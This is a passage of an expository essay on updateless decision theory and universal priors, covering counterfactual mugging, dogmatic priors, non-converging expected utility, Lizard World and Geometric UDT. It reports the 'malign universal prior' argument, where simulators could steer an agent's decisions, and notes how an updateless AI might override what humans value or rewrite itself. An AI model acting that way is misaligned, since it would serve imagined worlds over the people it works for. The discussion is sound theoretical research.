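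Sterkenburg adds two qualifications. The factor is constant only for a fixed pair of machines. If we choose a sequence first, we can find machines that make the ratio of its two weights as large as we like. Even with fixed machines, the two forecasters never come to agree on some sequences, although any computable source of data has probability zero of producing such a sequence.

The choice of prior matters more for decisions than for predictions because decisions compare alternatives. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) notes that AIXI's predictions are only guaranteed to converge along the history that actually occurs. To choose an action, AIXI also has to estimate the consequences of actions it won't take, and it may never get evidence about those.

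An updateless agent has the same difficulty with branches it has already ruled out. If a forecaster's machine makes the description of one hypothesis seven bits too long, seven observations that are each twice as probable under that hypothesis as under its rival will offset the error. An updateless agent in Omega's game never makes this correction, because it keeps its original weights.

### The mugging in bits

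Let the shortest program for the asked branch have length a and the shortest program for the paid branch have length b, and ignore longer programs. The weights are then 2^−a and 2^−b, and paying is the better policy if

10,000 · 2^−b > 100 · 2^−a, or b − a < log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64.

An updateless agent should therefore pay if the paid branch takes up to six more bits to describe than the asked branch, and refuse if it takes seven or more. The values below use the two weights rescaled to add up to 1.

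| Extra bits for the paid branch | Weight of the paid branch | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 99.2% | $9,922 |
| 0 | 50% | $4,950 |
| 6 | 1.54% | $55 |
| 7 | 0.78% | −$22 |

Two programming languages can easily differ by this much. Suppose that the programs for the two branches differ only in how they state the result of Omega's coin toss. If a language encodes heads as 0 and tails as 1, the branches get equal weight. If it encodes heads as 00000001 and tails as 1, the program for the branch where Omega pays is seven bits longer. Both languages can describe every computable world, and a very short interpreter translates between them, but an agent using the first pays Omega and an agent using the second refuses.

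A defender of the universal prior can call the second language contrived, since nobody has a reason to treat heads and tails so differently. This seems right for a coin, where swapping the two labels changes nothing important. It is less convincing for worlds that differ in content, because we can't use symmetry to decide whether one takes more bits to describe than another. Suppose one world contains No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If the programs for this world and for each of Omega's two branches are equally long, refusing is worth $3,333 and paying is worth $3,300. If the program for No-mega's world is one bit longer, refusing is worth $2,000 and paying is worth $3,960.

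Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity helps justify the weights in Solomonoff's prior, which is often presented as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The prior's forecasts are reliable because every computable hypothesis gets some positive weight, and the guarantee would hold even if short programs did not get more. He also cites a theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses. Success in forecasting is therefore no reason to trust the exact weights, which an updateless agent needs in the mugging. Garrabrant's view that he simply cares more about simple worlds would supply a reason, but he would still have to say which language he uses to measure their simplicity.

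### Dogmatic priors

A badly chosen machine can also ruin an agent in problems without any predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the value of a policy scaled to the same range. For any computable policy π and any small number ε, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises more than ε. They call this a dogmatic prior, and the construction has three steps:

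1. Take any universal prior over environments, and let ξ be the average of all the environments under that prior.
2. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves just like ξ while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
3. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

The result still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99% confident that departing from π will eliminate all future reward. The most it can expect from departing is about 0.0099, which is less than it expects from following π. It therefore never departs, and never learns that departing would not have eliminated its reward.

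The machine behind this prior need not look strange by the usual test. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can run any program for the original machine with at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up. When ε is 0.01, that is seven bits, the same number that reverses the decision in the mugging. Translating in the other direction takes more bits because the original machine needs a description of π.

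Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it predicts well under any prior, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

For an agent that cares only about its first m steps, Leike and Hutter construct another universal prior under which every policy is equally good. The machine that defines this prior reads m extra random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. They regard this machine as unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits and it has to be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime changes.

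These results undermine a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter also show that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any two different policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. One therefore cannot resolve Dai's doubts about arbitrariness by finding a prior whose policy does best in every environment.

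The theorem is about AIXI, which updates, but it also applies to updateless agents in the same environments. AIXI's environments respond only to actions the agent has taken, so the sum over environments splits by observation, as it did for the commuter. Wyeth and Hutter likewise observe that a policy that is best at the start remains best after every history with nonzero probability. An updateless agent with a dogmatic prior will therefore follow π too. The problem is not specific to the universal prior. Leike and Hutter say that it affects nearly any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions, if we can choose the weights freely. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to sets of environments that do not include their own average.

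Updateless agents are worse off when one world's payoff depends on what the agent would do in another. AIXI abandons π once it expects almost no utility from following it, but an updateless agent may not. Suppose that a world with a prior weight of 1/2 gives utility 1 if the agent would follow π after every possible observation, and 0 otherwise. The agent then makes an observation, with a prior probability of 5%, that rules this world out. Following π now gives utility 0, and departing from it gives utility 1. An updating agent departs, but an updateless agent compares a gain of 0.05 in prior expected utility with a loss of 0.5 and keeps following π, just as agents obey the lizards in Lizard World.

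One remedy for AIXI is to make it explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does. The average performance of BayesExp approaches the best possible, whichever machine defines its prior. But the agent has to take actions that it believes are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous, and it may end up in a trap, where even the best policy gets little reward. Exploration would not help the updateless agent in the last example, because it already has the evidence against the world that threatens it.

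Another remedy is to find a natural machine and exclude the rest. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. We could also accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine. In the mugging, this test would have to exclude differences of seven bits.

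### When expected utility does not converge

A prior that includes every computable world includes some where the stakes are enormous. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that such a prior can leave an agent with no expected utilities to compare. His agent feeds a number into an unknown function and assigns a utility to the output. He assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and that these probabilities do not shrink faster than every computable rate. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning that utilities stay between some minimum and maximum.

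The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce extremely large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs that stop. B(n) exceeds any computable function of n for infinitely many n. The weight of a hypothesis falls at a computable rate, roughly halving with each added bit, so infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to offset their small weights. For example, a hypothesis with weight 2^−n and utility above 2^n adds more than 1 to the sum. Since infinitely many terms are at least 1 in size, the sum does not converge.

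De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to policies for an agent that keeps acting and observing. If utility is unbounded above in a computable way, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility is always undefined. More data doesn't help, because infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem fit any finite record of observations. Updating and updateless agents both face this problem. The $4,950 advantage of paying Omega can't justify paying if the expected utilities of paying and refusing are both undefined.

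De Blanc's theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. Dai's agents have preferences about what happens in a world, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands. But the same difficulty could arise for an agent that values a world in proportion to the number of happy people in it, because a fairly short program can generate a world with B(n) of them.

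According to de Blanc, the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge. He also mentions excluding some computable worlds, or using a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if utility equals the complexity of what the agent perceives, it has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. Someone who reads the weights as degrees of caring might prefer to care much less about worlds with enormous stakes. Choices depend only on the product of weight and utility, so this can have the same effect as bounding utility, but the weights would no longer follow the universal prior's rule.

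Even a bounded utility function does not guarantee a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They avoid such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

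### Worlds that contain simulators

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may give considerable weight to worlds whose inhabitants want to manipulate whoever uses it. Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and Wyeth restates it with two imaginary worlds. In Predictoria, an agent uses the universal prior to make important decisions. In Adversaria, another simple world, life evolves and a civilisation comes to care about what happens in other worlds. The civilisation runs many simulations of agents like the one in Predictoria and intervenes just after they make a decision, for instance to punish choices it dislikes. If the agent in Predictoria thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, it will try to please the simulators.

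Dai explains why the simulations might have so much weight. Suppose that Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. The description lengths are then:

| Hypothesis | What the program must specify |
|---|---|
| The agent is in the real Predictoria | Laws of physics, Predictoria's starting conditions, location of the planet |
| The agent is in one particular simulation | Laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions, location of the simulation |

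Specifying the simulators takes no extra bits, because they arise from Adversaria's laws and starting conditions. If the corresponding items have similar lengths, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. A trillion simulations would together have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits.

Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if a good method of reasoning leads us to take simulations seriously, then we should, and nobody has been manipulated. He changed his mind partly because the universal prior does not assume that its user is a computer or a brain inside the world. Under the prior, the observations could have come from the middle of a star. A program for the real Predictoria therefore needs extra bits to locate an agent's sensors. Programs for Adversaria can leave out much of that information, because Adversaria simulates only decision-makers.

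Wyeth still thinks the argument depends on many demanding conditions. Adversaria's program has to be short, yet life must evolve there without being written into the program, and fairly early, because a later moment takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must want to influence other worlds, have huge amounts of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with simulators elsewhere. The agent in Predictoria must also be able to work out what they want. Whenever an important decision passes without an intervention, the simulation hypothesis loses weight, though perhaps slowly. Dai replies that the simulators could keep starting new simulations that match everything the agent has seen so far. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses the prior is probably not malign in practice.

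Other replies question whether the universal prior is the source of the problem. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that simulators would need to understand the prior well enough to control it, using much less computing power than the prior itself requires, and doubts that this is possible. Someone replied that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same task can differ enormously in efficiency. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi argues that the problem follows from a more general argument about simulations. If he is right, replacing the universal prior with another broad prior may not remove the threat.

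One commenter on Wyeth's post thought simulators were a problem for decision theory, not for the prior, because an agent that would never give in to them gives them no reason to simulate it. Another commenter replied that an agent can't choose how to respond without a model of its situation, and that this model comes from the prior.

The updateless rule shows when each of them is right. Suppose that giving in means a loss of c in the real world, which has weight r, and that the simulators have weight s and would inflict a loss of g on an agent that resists. If they run the simulation only when they predict that the agent will give in, the weighted loss is zero for resisting and rc for giving in, so the agent should resist however large s is. If they run it whatever they predict, the weighted loss for resisting is sg, and the agent should give in when sg is greater than rc. An agent that is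 unsure which kind of simulator it faces has to weigh both possibilities, and a difference of a few bits in program length may change which choice is better.

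## Broad priors and the failure to learn

An agent that gives a hypothesis zero weight can never come to believe it. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in therefore needs a broad prior, one that spreads its weight over many possible worlds. A broad prior is usually safe for an updating agent, because evidence rules out the worlds that turn out not to be its own. An updateless agent keeps the weights it gave those worlds, and if its acts affect payoffs in them, it may go on acting to improve payoffs there however much it learns.

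Abram Demski raises this problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which introduced the weekly mugging and Lizard World. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually assume that its prior matches the probabilities in the story. Demski asks how the agent could have got such a prior. A more realistic agent has learned from experience that Omega is honest and tosses fair coins. But a prior broad enough to allow that learning also covers many other worlds, and the agent pays only if none of them gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

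### One coin, every week

Demski's first case is the weekly mugging, in which every $100 demand and every $10,000 prize depends on the same coin toss, week after week forever. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that its utility is proportional to money, and that it discounts later money so that the total stays finite. If money t weeks away is worth d^t times as much as money now, with d between 0 and 1, paying in a set of weeks T is worth

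Σ 4,950 · d^t,

where the sum runs over the weeks in T. Each week adds a positive amount, so the best policy is to pay every time. If d is 0.999, this policy is worth $4.95 million under the prior. In the asked branch, it costs $100,000 in discounted money and brings nothing.

If Omega instead tossed a new coin each week, an agent that paid after every tails would win about half the time and could expect to be $495,000 ahead after a hundred weeks. Its chance of never winning would be 2^−100. Paying would make the agent richer in nearly every branch, whereas with a single coin it makes the agent poorer forever in branches with half the total weight. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment in the single-coin case.

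Wei Dai replied that paying every week seemed fine to him. Another reader compared the case to a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison is fair because the agent learns in the first week how the coin landed and learns nothing relevant after that. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share his worry, and said his second case was more convincing.

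### Lizard World

In Demski's second case, half the agent's prior weight lies on a world ruled by lizards who value updating for its own sake. They reward an agent if its policy is the one an updating agent would follow, leaving aside the incentive that they themselves create. The other half of the weight lies on Earth, where Omega tosses its fair coin. If R is the lizards' reward in dollars, the payoffs are:

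| World | Prior weight | Pay Omega | Refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, asked branch | 1/4 | −$100 | $0 |
| Earth, paid branch | 1/4 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Lizard World | 1/2 | $0 | R |

Paying is worth 2,500 − 25 = $2,475 and refusing is worth R/2, so the agent should refuse if R is more than $4,950. It refuses on Earth even though it knows it will never meet the lizards.

If Lizard World has weight λ and Earth has weight 1 − λ, the reward must exceed $4,950(1 − λ)/λ. This is $44,550 when λ is 10%, $490,050 when it is 1%, and about $4.95 billion when it is one in a million. A less probable Lizard World can therefore have the same effect if it offers a larger reward, unless the agent's utility has an upper limit.

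No-mega, the being that pays agents who would refuse Omega, tests the response to one request, but the lizards reward a whole way of deciding. The agent may therefore also refuse in other problems where the payoff in one branch depends on what it would do in another. If it does, it behaves on Earth just as an updating agent would and loses the advantage that was supposed to be the reason for being updateless.

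A different world in the prior could make an updateless agent do worse than an updating agent even in everyday decisions. Suppose the commuter from the umbrella problem gives 10% of the prior to a world that rewards people who would never carry an umbrella on Earth. Never carrying one lowers expected utility on Earth from −0.5 to −3, a loss of 2.25 after weighting by Earth's 90% of the prior. If the reward is worth more than 22.5 units of utility, an updateless commuter leaves the umbrella at home under a grey sky, while an updating commuter who knows this is Earth takes it.

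One reader objected that such worlds matter only if those that reward an act outweigh those that punish it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still doubts that the rewards and punishments all cancel. He expects that an agent whose prior was not designed to avoid the problem will often respond more to other possibilities than to what it knows about its own branch.

### Odd priors and updating agents

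Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An updating agent might be almost certain that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai suggested that if a reasonable prior gives little weight to such a God, it should also give little weight to worlds that interfere with paying Omega.

Demski thinks that updating agents have better defences. A hypothesis about God assigns probabilities to possible observations, so evidence can count against it. Suppose the hypothesis starts with even odds and predicts a visible miracle each day with probability 1/2, while its rival predicts none. After twenty days without a miracle, its odds have fallen to about one in a million. An updating agent will then eat the apple unless the promised reward is about a million times as valuable as the apple.

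An updateless agent does the same if God rewards only what people actually do in God's world. The sum over worlds then splits by observation, and worlds with both God and twenty days without miracles have very little weight. The agents disagree if God instead rewards people in every version of that world for what they would do after twenty days without miracles. An updateless agent then counts the full prior weight of God's world, including the versions where it has seen miracles, and may give up apples forever.

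Demski's answer works less well for the God that Dai described, who does nothing visible before death. If that hypothesis predicts the same observations as its rival, evidence never changes the odds between them. A dogmatic prior traps AIXI in the same way. Demski also relies on simplicity, which may give a complicated religious hypothesis a low weight from the start, and on people giving the agent direct feedback about its value estimates. Both can help an updating agent even when the evidence doesn't.

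Feedback does not reduce the lizards' prior weight, and Demski doubts that favouring simpler hypotheses will reduce it enough. A hypothesis in which lizards reward behaviour on Earth has to specify Earth, which makes it longer, but one in which they reward behaviour across many worlds does not. If utility is bounded, the lizards may have to divide a limited reward among those worlds, leaving less at stake on Earth. Demski notes that they could avoid this by reserving the whole reward for agents who refuse every counterfactual mugging everywhere.

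Dai thought the real difficulty was the philosophical question of what priors should contain, not learning. Demski agreed that the two are closely connected. The philosophical question is more pressing for an updateless agent, because the agent can't rely on later evidence to correct a bad prior.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to make the complaint precise. Let P_0 be the agent's original prior and P_n the result of updating it on the first n observations.

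- Learning-UDT requires that, for every n, there is a time t_n after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under P_n.
- Eventual Learning requires the agent, at each time t, to follow UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f increases monotonically without bound.

Learning-UDT applies to n = 0 as well, so the agent must eventually follow its original prior and all the updated ones. This is possible only if the same acts eventually become best under all of them. In the weekly mugging on one coin, this never happens, because paying is always better under P_0 and refusing is always better under P_1, which includes the result of the toss. An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT therefore can't have a prior in which such a game matters. The condition keeps the updateless rule but narrows the prior, since it allows one branch to depend on another only temporarily.

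A critic in Demski's dialogue objects that ignoring permanent links between branches is a delusion unless the world has none. Demski concedes that such links could exist. He suggests that an agent with limited computing power might satisfy the condition anyway, because it can believe in only finitely many of them at a time.

Eventual Learning allows any prior but gives up the rule that the prior stays fixed. Suppose an agent learns with a delay of ten weeks, so that it uses P_0 for the first ten weeks and P_(t−10) in each later week t. In the one-coin game, it pays ten times and refuses from week 11 onwards. It loses $1,000 in the asked branch and would have gained $100,000 in the paid branch. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent's current prior never includes the latest toss, so the agent always pays. An agent whose prior gives weight to the lizards stops giving them weight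 ten weeks after learning that it is on Earth, and then starts to pay Omega for recent tosses.

The drawback is dynamic inconsistency. By the original prior, the agent in the one-coin game gives up an expected $4,950 every week after the tenth, so at the start it has a reason to bind itself to keep paying. A predictor can also exploit the delay. If Omega announces each result ten weeks before asking for money, the agent will always refuse and never win a prize. A longer delay would prevent this but also keep the agent obeying the lizards for longer.

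Demski uses Eventual Learning to illustrate how UDT can fail to learn, without claiming that rationality requires it. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an agent satisfy both UDT and the learning conditions. The critic says that any departure from UDT gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself. Demski answers that an updateless agent with a poor prior might rewrite itself too. In 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that UDT was stable. He and his colleagues later proved some, but only under strong limits on self-modification.

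A reader gave another reason for doubt. A programmer's choice to make an AI act a certain way may be correlated with different things than the AI's own choice a thousand years later. The programmer's choice might resemble those of other evolved beings, while the AI's might resemble those of other superintelligences. An updateless agent that reasons from such correlations could therefore prefer to fix the later decision now. Demski replied that a stability theorem would have to assume there are no such differences.

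### Bargaining between branches

An agent could also treat the choice of policy as a bargain between its hypotheses, an idea that Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. A very small gain for any party lowers the product, so a large benefit to one hypothesis does not automatically justify ruining another.

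Demski illustrates this with five demands that all depend on one coin flip. The agent starts with $500, and the fallback in each branch is $0. Each $100 payment reduces final wealth in the branch where the agent is asked to pay and adds $10,000 in the branch where it is paid.

| Payments | Final wealth, paid branch | Final wealth, asked branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
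| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice. An updateless agent with even odds would pay all five times, because its expected final wealth after k payments is 500 + 4,950k dollars.

Demski notes that a bargain may weight the two sides of a fair coin unequally. In this example, stopping at two payments is optimal under a fixed prior only if the paid branch has a weight of exactly 1/101, at which a payment has zero expected value. Any number of payments is then equally good, so the weights alone do not explain why the agent stops at two.

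Risk aversion could explain why the agent pays twice. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with even odds and logarithmic utility of wealth would also pay twice. The example therefore doesn't show that a fixed prior is the cause.

The result also depends heavily on the fallback, which is what each branch gets if the two fail to agree. We might expect each to keep its $500 rather than end up with nothing. With that fallback, any payment would leave the asked branch worse off than no deal, so it would refuse to pay. Demski acknowledges that the asked branch has no motive to bargain over a single mugging. He imagines the payments as part of a larger agreement between hypotheses, and calls the analysis "hand-wavy".

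### Revising the prior

An agent that commits to a policy may later think of a possibility that would have changed the commitment. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two responses in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, but without conditioning on its observations. It then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with what it has already done.

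Their name for this approach comes from the open-minded Bayesianism of Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, in which agents can add hypotheses they had not previously considered. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) studies whether such agents' beliefs approach the truth.

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a game of Chicken. A predictor works out Alice's policy and then decides whether to swerve or hold course. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if she holds course and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor holds course, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would hold course whatever it does, so at first she plans never to swerve.

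Then she sees the predictor hold course, and it first occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to facing a crazy one. Always holding course is worth −10c, and swerving when the predictor holds course is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is more than 1/10. If she gives both kinds of predictor equal prior probability, always holding course is worth −5, so she swerves. If she gives the crazy kind a prior of only 5%, always holding course is worth −0.5, so she holds course even though the predictor in front of her is not swerving.

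A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that holding course will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will hold course. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by keeping her original plan. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and choose the best policy under its revised prior. They prefer choosing the best policy, because an agent that cares only about avoiding exploitation must accept a policy it considers worse overall.

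Thinking of new possibilities does not solve Demski's two problems. An agent in the weekly mugging has known about heads and tails from the start, and an agent with a very broad prior has already considered the lizards. For an agent that has never considered the lizards, thinking of new possibilities may even make things worse, because a mention of them is enough to give it a reason to stop paying Omega. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, would keep the odds between heads and tails unchanged when the agent adds Lizard World, but it does not determine how much weight Lizard World should get, and the decision depends on that weight.

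Philosophical reflection could help more. A commenter who helped formulate open-minded updatelessness said the original idea also allowed agents to revise a prior after reflecting on how to set one. An agent could then decide that it should never have given the lizards half the weight. Macé and colleagues leave this kind of revision for future work. The LessWrong wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

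### Two candidate human priors

Demski uses a thought experiment to argue for revising the prior. Suppose we know exactly what humans value and can build an AI that follows UDT, but still have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI may sacrifice our interests for the sake of worlds we do not believe in. If it contains too much information, the AI may refuse trades between branches even when we would endorse those trades. Our own prior is the natural choice, but we do not know exactly what it is.

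Suppose we have narrowed the choice of prior to two candidates, P_1 and P_2, and the AI can later find out which is ours. If the AI stays updateless about which is ours and gives each candidate a weight of one half, P_2 may have enough influence to cause an outcome that is catastrophic according to P_1. We would want the AI to discard P_2 once it learned that P_1 was ours. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which beliefs we endorse, and that we should therefore not commit to our current best guess either.

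One reader doubted that an AI needs to update in order to use the result of a computation. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs $10,000 to open, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless AI will do the computation and open the envelope with $100, or open neither if it has no time. It doesn't need to update because its policy already specifies what to do for each result.

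Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis concerns payoffs in its own world. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a fuller example, in which humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and a powerful AI can tell which. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. But people may care as much about what the AI would have made in the world where humans had the other values as about what it makes in their own. Diffractor calls hypotheses in which people care this way nosy neighbours.

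| Policy | Expected utility if only the actual world matters | Expected utility if both worlds matter |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |

The updateless AI makes what humans value if only the actual world matters, but if both worlds matter, it always makes rainbows, even when it can see that humans value puppies. Demski does not want to give zero probability to nosy hypotheses, in which other worlds matter too, because human values may be like this. Anyone who cares about suffering in worlds other than their own has such values.

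Geometric UDT applies Nash bargaining with the updating policy as the fallback. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Π [U_h(π) − U_h(π₀)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses h, U_h is expected utility if h is true, and π₀ is the updating policy. No hypothesis may end up worse off than under π₀. (Without this requirement, two losses could multiply to give a large positive product, as a reader pointed out.) In the example, the fallback is worth 90 if humans value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Always making rainbows would be worth 0 and 200, so the puppy hypothesis rejects it. No other policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the AI can simply make what humans value. It gives up 5 units of prior expected utility to avoid failing humans completely in one of the two cases.

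A commenter argued that always making rainbows is right if people care about both worlds equally, since rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds represent how much people care about each world. But if the odds represent uncertainty about what people value, he prefers a policy that does reasonably well by their true values, whichever those are.

Geometric UDT would stop the commuter from giving up umbrellas for another world's reward, because Earth would be worse off than under the fallback. It would not help the agent in Lizard World, where the updating policy already earns the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would leave the lizard hypothesis worse off, so that hypothesis could block the payment even with a weight of one in a million.

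Demski discusses another limitation, which arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so no policy can make both of their factors in the product positive. The method then ranks the fallback equal to policies that would be better under all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, as may happen with a very broad set, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests that the agent might instead seek agreement within a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true human values.

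### Safe updates and traps

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubts that any general rule can tell an agent which updates are safe. Information helps an agent choose well in its own branch, but if the agent changes its policy in response, it may stop coordinating with versions of itself that observed something else. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, it has already updated. Otherwise, it is still following its prior.

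Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to fear information, because they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto accepts that UDT is the right way to maximise expected utility under a given prior, but worries that the past self may have known very little. He compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet, which maximises expected wealth but usually ends in ruin. Updating agents might survive longer, although he admits that others might exploit them until they had little left.

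Soto's argument applies to Demski's proposal to update only on which beliefs we endorse. Omega could base a prize on whether an agent would keep its old prior after changing its mind about philosophy. Updating would then forfeit the prize, as it does when the agent learns the result of a toss. Demski is willing to assume in a formal theory that such cases don't occur, provided that agents following it still behave sensibly when they do. In repeated problems, he would accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others, to get part of the benefit of each approach. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose between the two each time.

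Soto and Demski also disagree about what research to do next. Soto would study which kinds of information have been safe to learn in our environment, since no method works in every environment. Demski thinks general theory can make progress by starting from strong assumptions and gradually relaxing them.

Vanessa Kosoy compares the problem to traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo. Suppose an unfamiliar mushroom is either deadly or an excellent food. An agent that eats it may die, and one that never eats it cannot learn that it was safe. No policy does well in both cases, so a cautious agent has to rely on its prior. The weekly mugging also has no such policy, because paying does badly if the coin landed tails and refusing does badly if it landed heads. The agent facing Omega has the evidence that the mushroom eater lacks, but an updateless agent can't use it without giving up the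 policy it chose.

Learning theorists often assume that there are no traps, because they can't otherwise guarantee that an agent will learn to do well. Demski suggests limiting the links between branches for the same reason. According to Soto, Diffractor has unpublished results showing that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and eventually do well, as long as there isn't too much information that an agent would be better off not having.

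Kosoy concludes that an agent cannot both stay perfectly faithful to its prior and learn. She would have the agent keep its prior about physical facts, such as how Omega's coin landed, but learn about mathematical facts from experience.

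## Priors over unproved mathematical facts

An agent can be uncertain about a mathematical fact because it has not yet done the calculation. This is called logical uncertainty. For example, an agent can calculate the ten-thousandth digit of π without observing the world, but until it does, it can reasonably bet on the digit as if it were random.

The updateless rule assumes that the agent knows the utility of every policy in every world, so it does not allow for uncertainty about unproved mathematical facts. *Embedded Agency* describes such an agent, a player called Alexei who can hold a whole video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what any sequence of button presses would do in any given game. A real agent has to calculate the consequences of its actions, and its probabilities change as it does so.

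### Omega and a digit of π

Omega can use a distant binary digit of π in place of the coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been 0. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. The agent then computes the digit, finds a 0, and meets Omega. The branch in which Omega pays is now a contradiction, like a world where 2 + 2 = 5, whereas the coin could have landed the other way.

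The case for paying still seems to hold after the change. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* describes an AI that has to write a program, P, to play the game for it. The AI can't compute the digit, but P will have all the computing power it needs, and P's wins and losses go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is 1 and loses $100 if it is 0. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of π will take the bet, and P must then pay even when the digit is as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4.

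A commenter on the post doubted that uncertainty about mathematics differs at all from uncertainty about ordinary facts. In the commenter's example, a safe contains the answer to an ordinary factual question, and solving a mathematical problem reveals the combination. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution.

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov changed his counterfactual mugging problem to depend on π instead of a coin. He used the new version to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. Many readers kept the intuition. One said he would pay in every mugging based on a coin but leaned towards never paying in one based on π.

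### What Omega would be predicting

If Omega uses a coin, it can find out what the agent would do after tails by running the agent's program on the input "tails". But the agent may compute a digit of π itself instead of receiving it as an input. If the digit is 1 and the agent always computes it, no run of the unaltered program will show what the agent would do after finding a 0.

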